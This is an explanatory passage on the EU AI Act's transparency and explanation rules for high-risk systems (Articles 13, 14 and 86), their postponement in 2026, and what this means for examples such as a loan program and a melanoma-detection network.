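The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires that people be told about a system's limitations and the reasons for individual decisions, but the two kinds of information go to different people. The three most relevant articles apply to high-risk systems, which include many medical devices and systems used for credit scoring or recruitment.

| Article | Who gets something | What they get |
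|---|---|---|
| 13 | The organisation using the system | Instructions that cover its accuracy, its limitations and known circumstances that could make it less accurate |
| 14 | The person overseeing the system | A design that lets her understand its capacities and limitations, stay alert to overreliance, and override or stop it |
| 86 | The person affected by a decision | A clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements |

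None of the three requires anyone to explain a network's neurons. But Article 13 calls for information that helps the organisation interpret the system's output and, where applicable, explain it, so the law requires more than a list of failures. Article 86 covers credit scoring but not medical devices. Under the AI Act, a dermatologist's clinic would therefore be entitled to information about a melanoma network's limits, but her patient would have no matching right to an explanation.

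Article 86 also applies when a person makes the final decision. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for companies that use AI, notes that this makes it broader than Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, which covers only decisions made entirely by machine. An applicant like Ahmed, whom Loandao rejected, couldn't lose the right just because a loan officer had approved the rejection.

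Much of this isn't in force yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for purposes the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products, such as medical devices.

One reason for the delay is that the technical standards aren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. Companies that want to prepare therefore have only part of the technical guidance they expected.

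Lawmakers didn't postpone Article 86, so it appears to have applied since the AI Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. It gives people rights over decisions that involve high-risk systems, but the rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027 or later, so it's unclear what the article achieves until then.

The same regulation weakened the AI Act's duty to train staff. Companies originally had to ensure that employees who work with AI know enough about it, but now they have to take measures to help them develop that knowledge. A loan officer may therefore get a good description of a program's limits but little help in learning to use it.

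If a high-risk system is already in use before the AI Act's rules for its category start to apply, the Act will cover it only once its design changes significantly. As long as it didn't make such a change, a private bank in Europe could keep using a program like Loandao after December 2027 without having to document its limits, even though Loandao's problem was that nobody had updated it. If a public authority were using the program, both the authority and the developer would have to comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design stayed the same.
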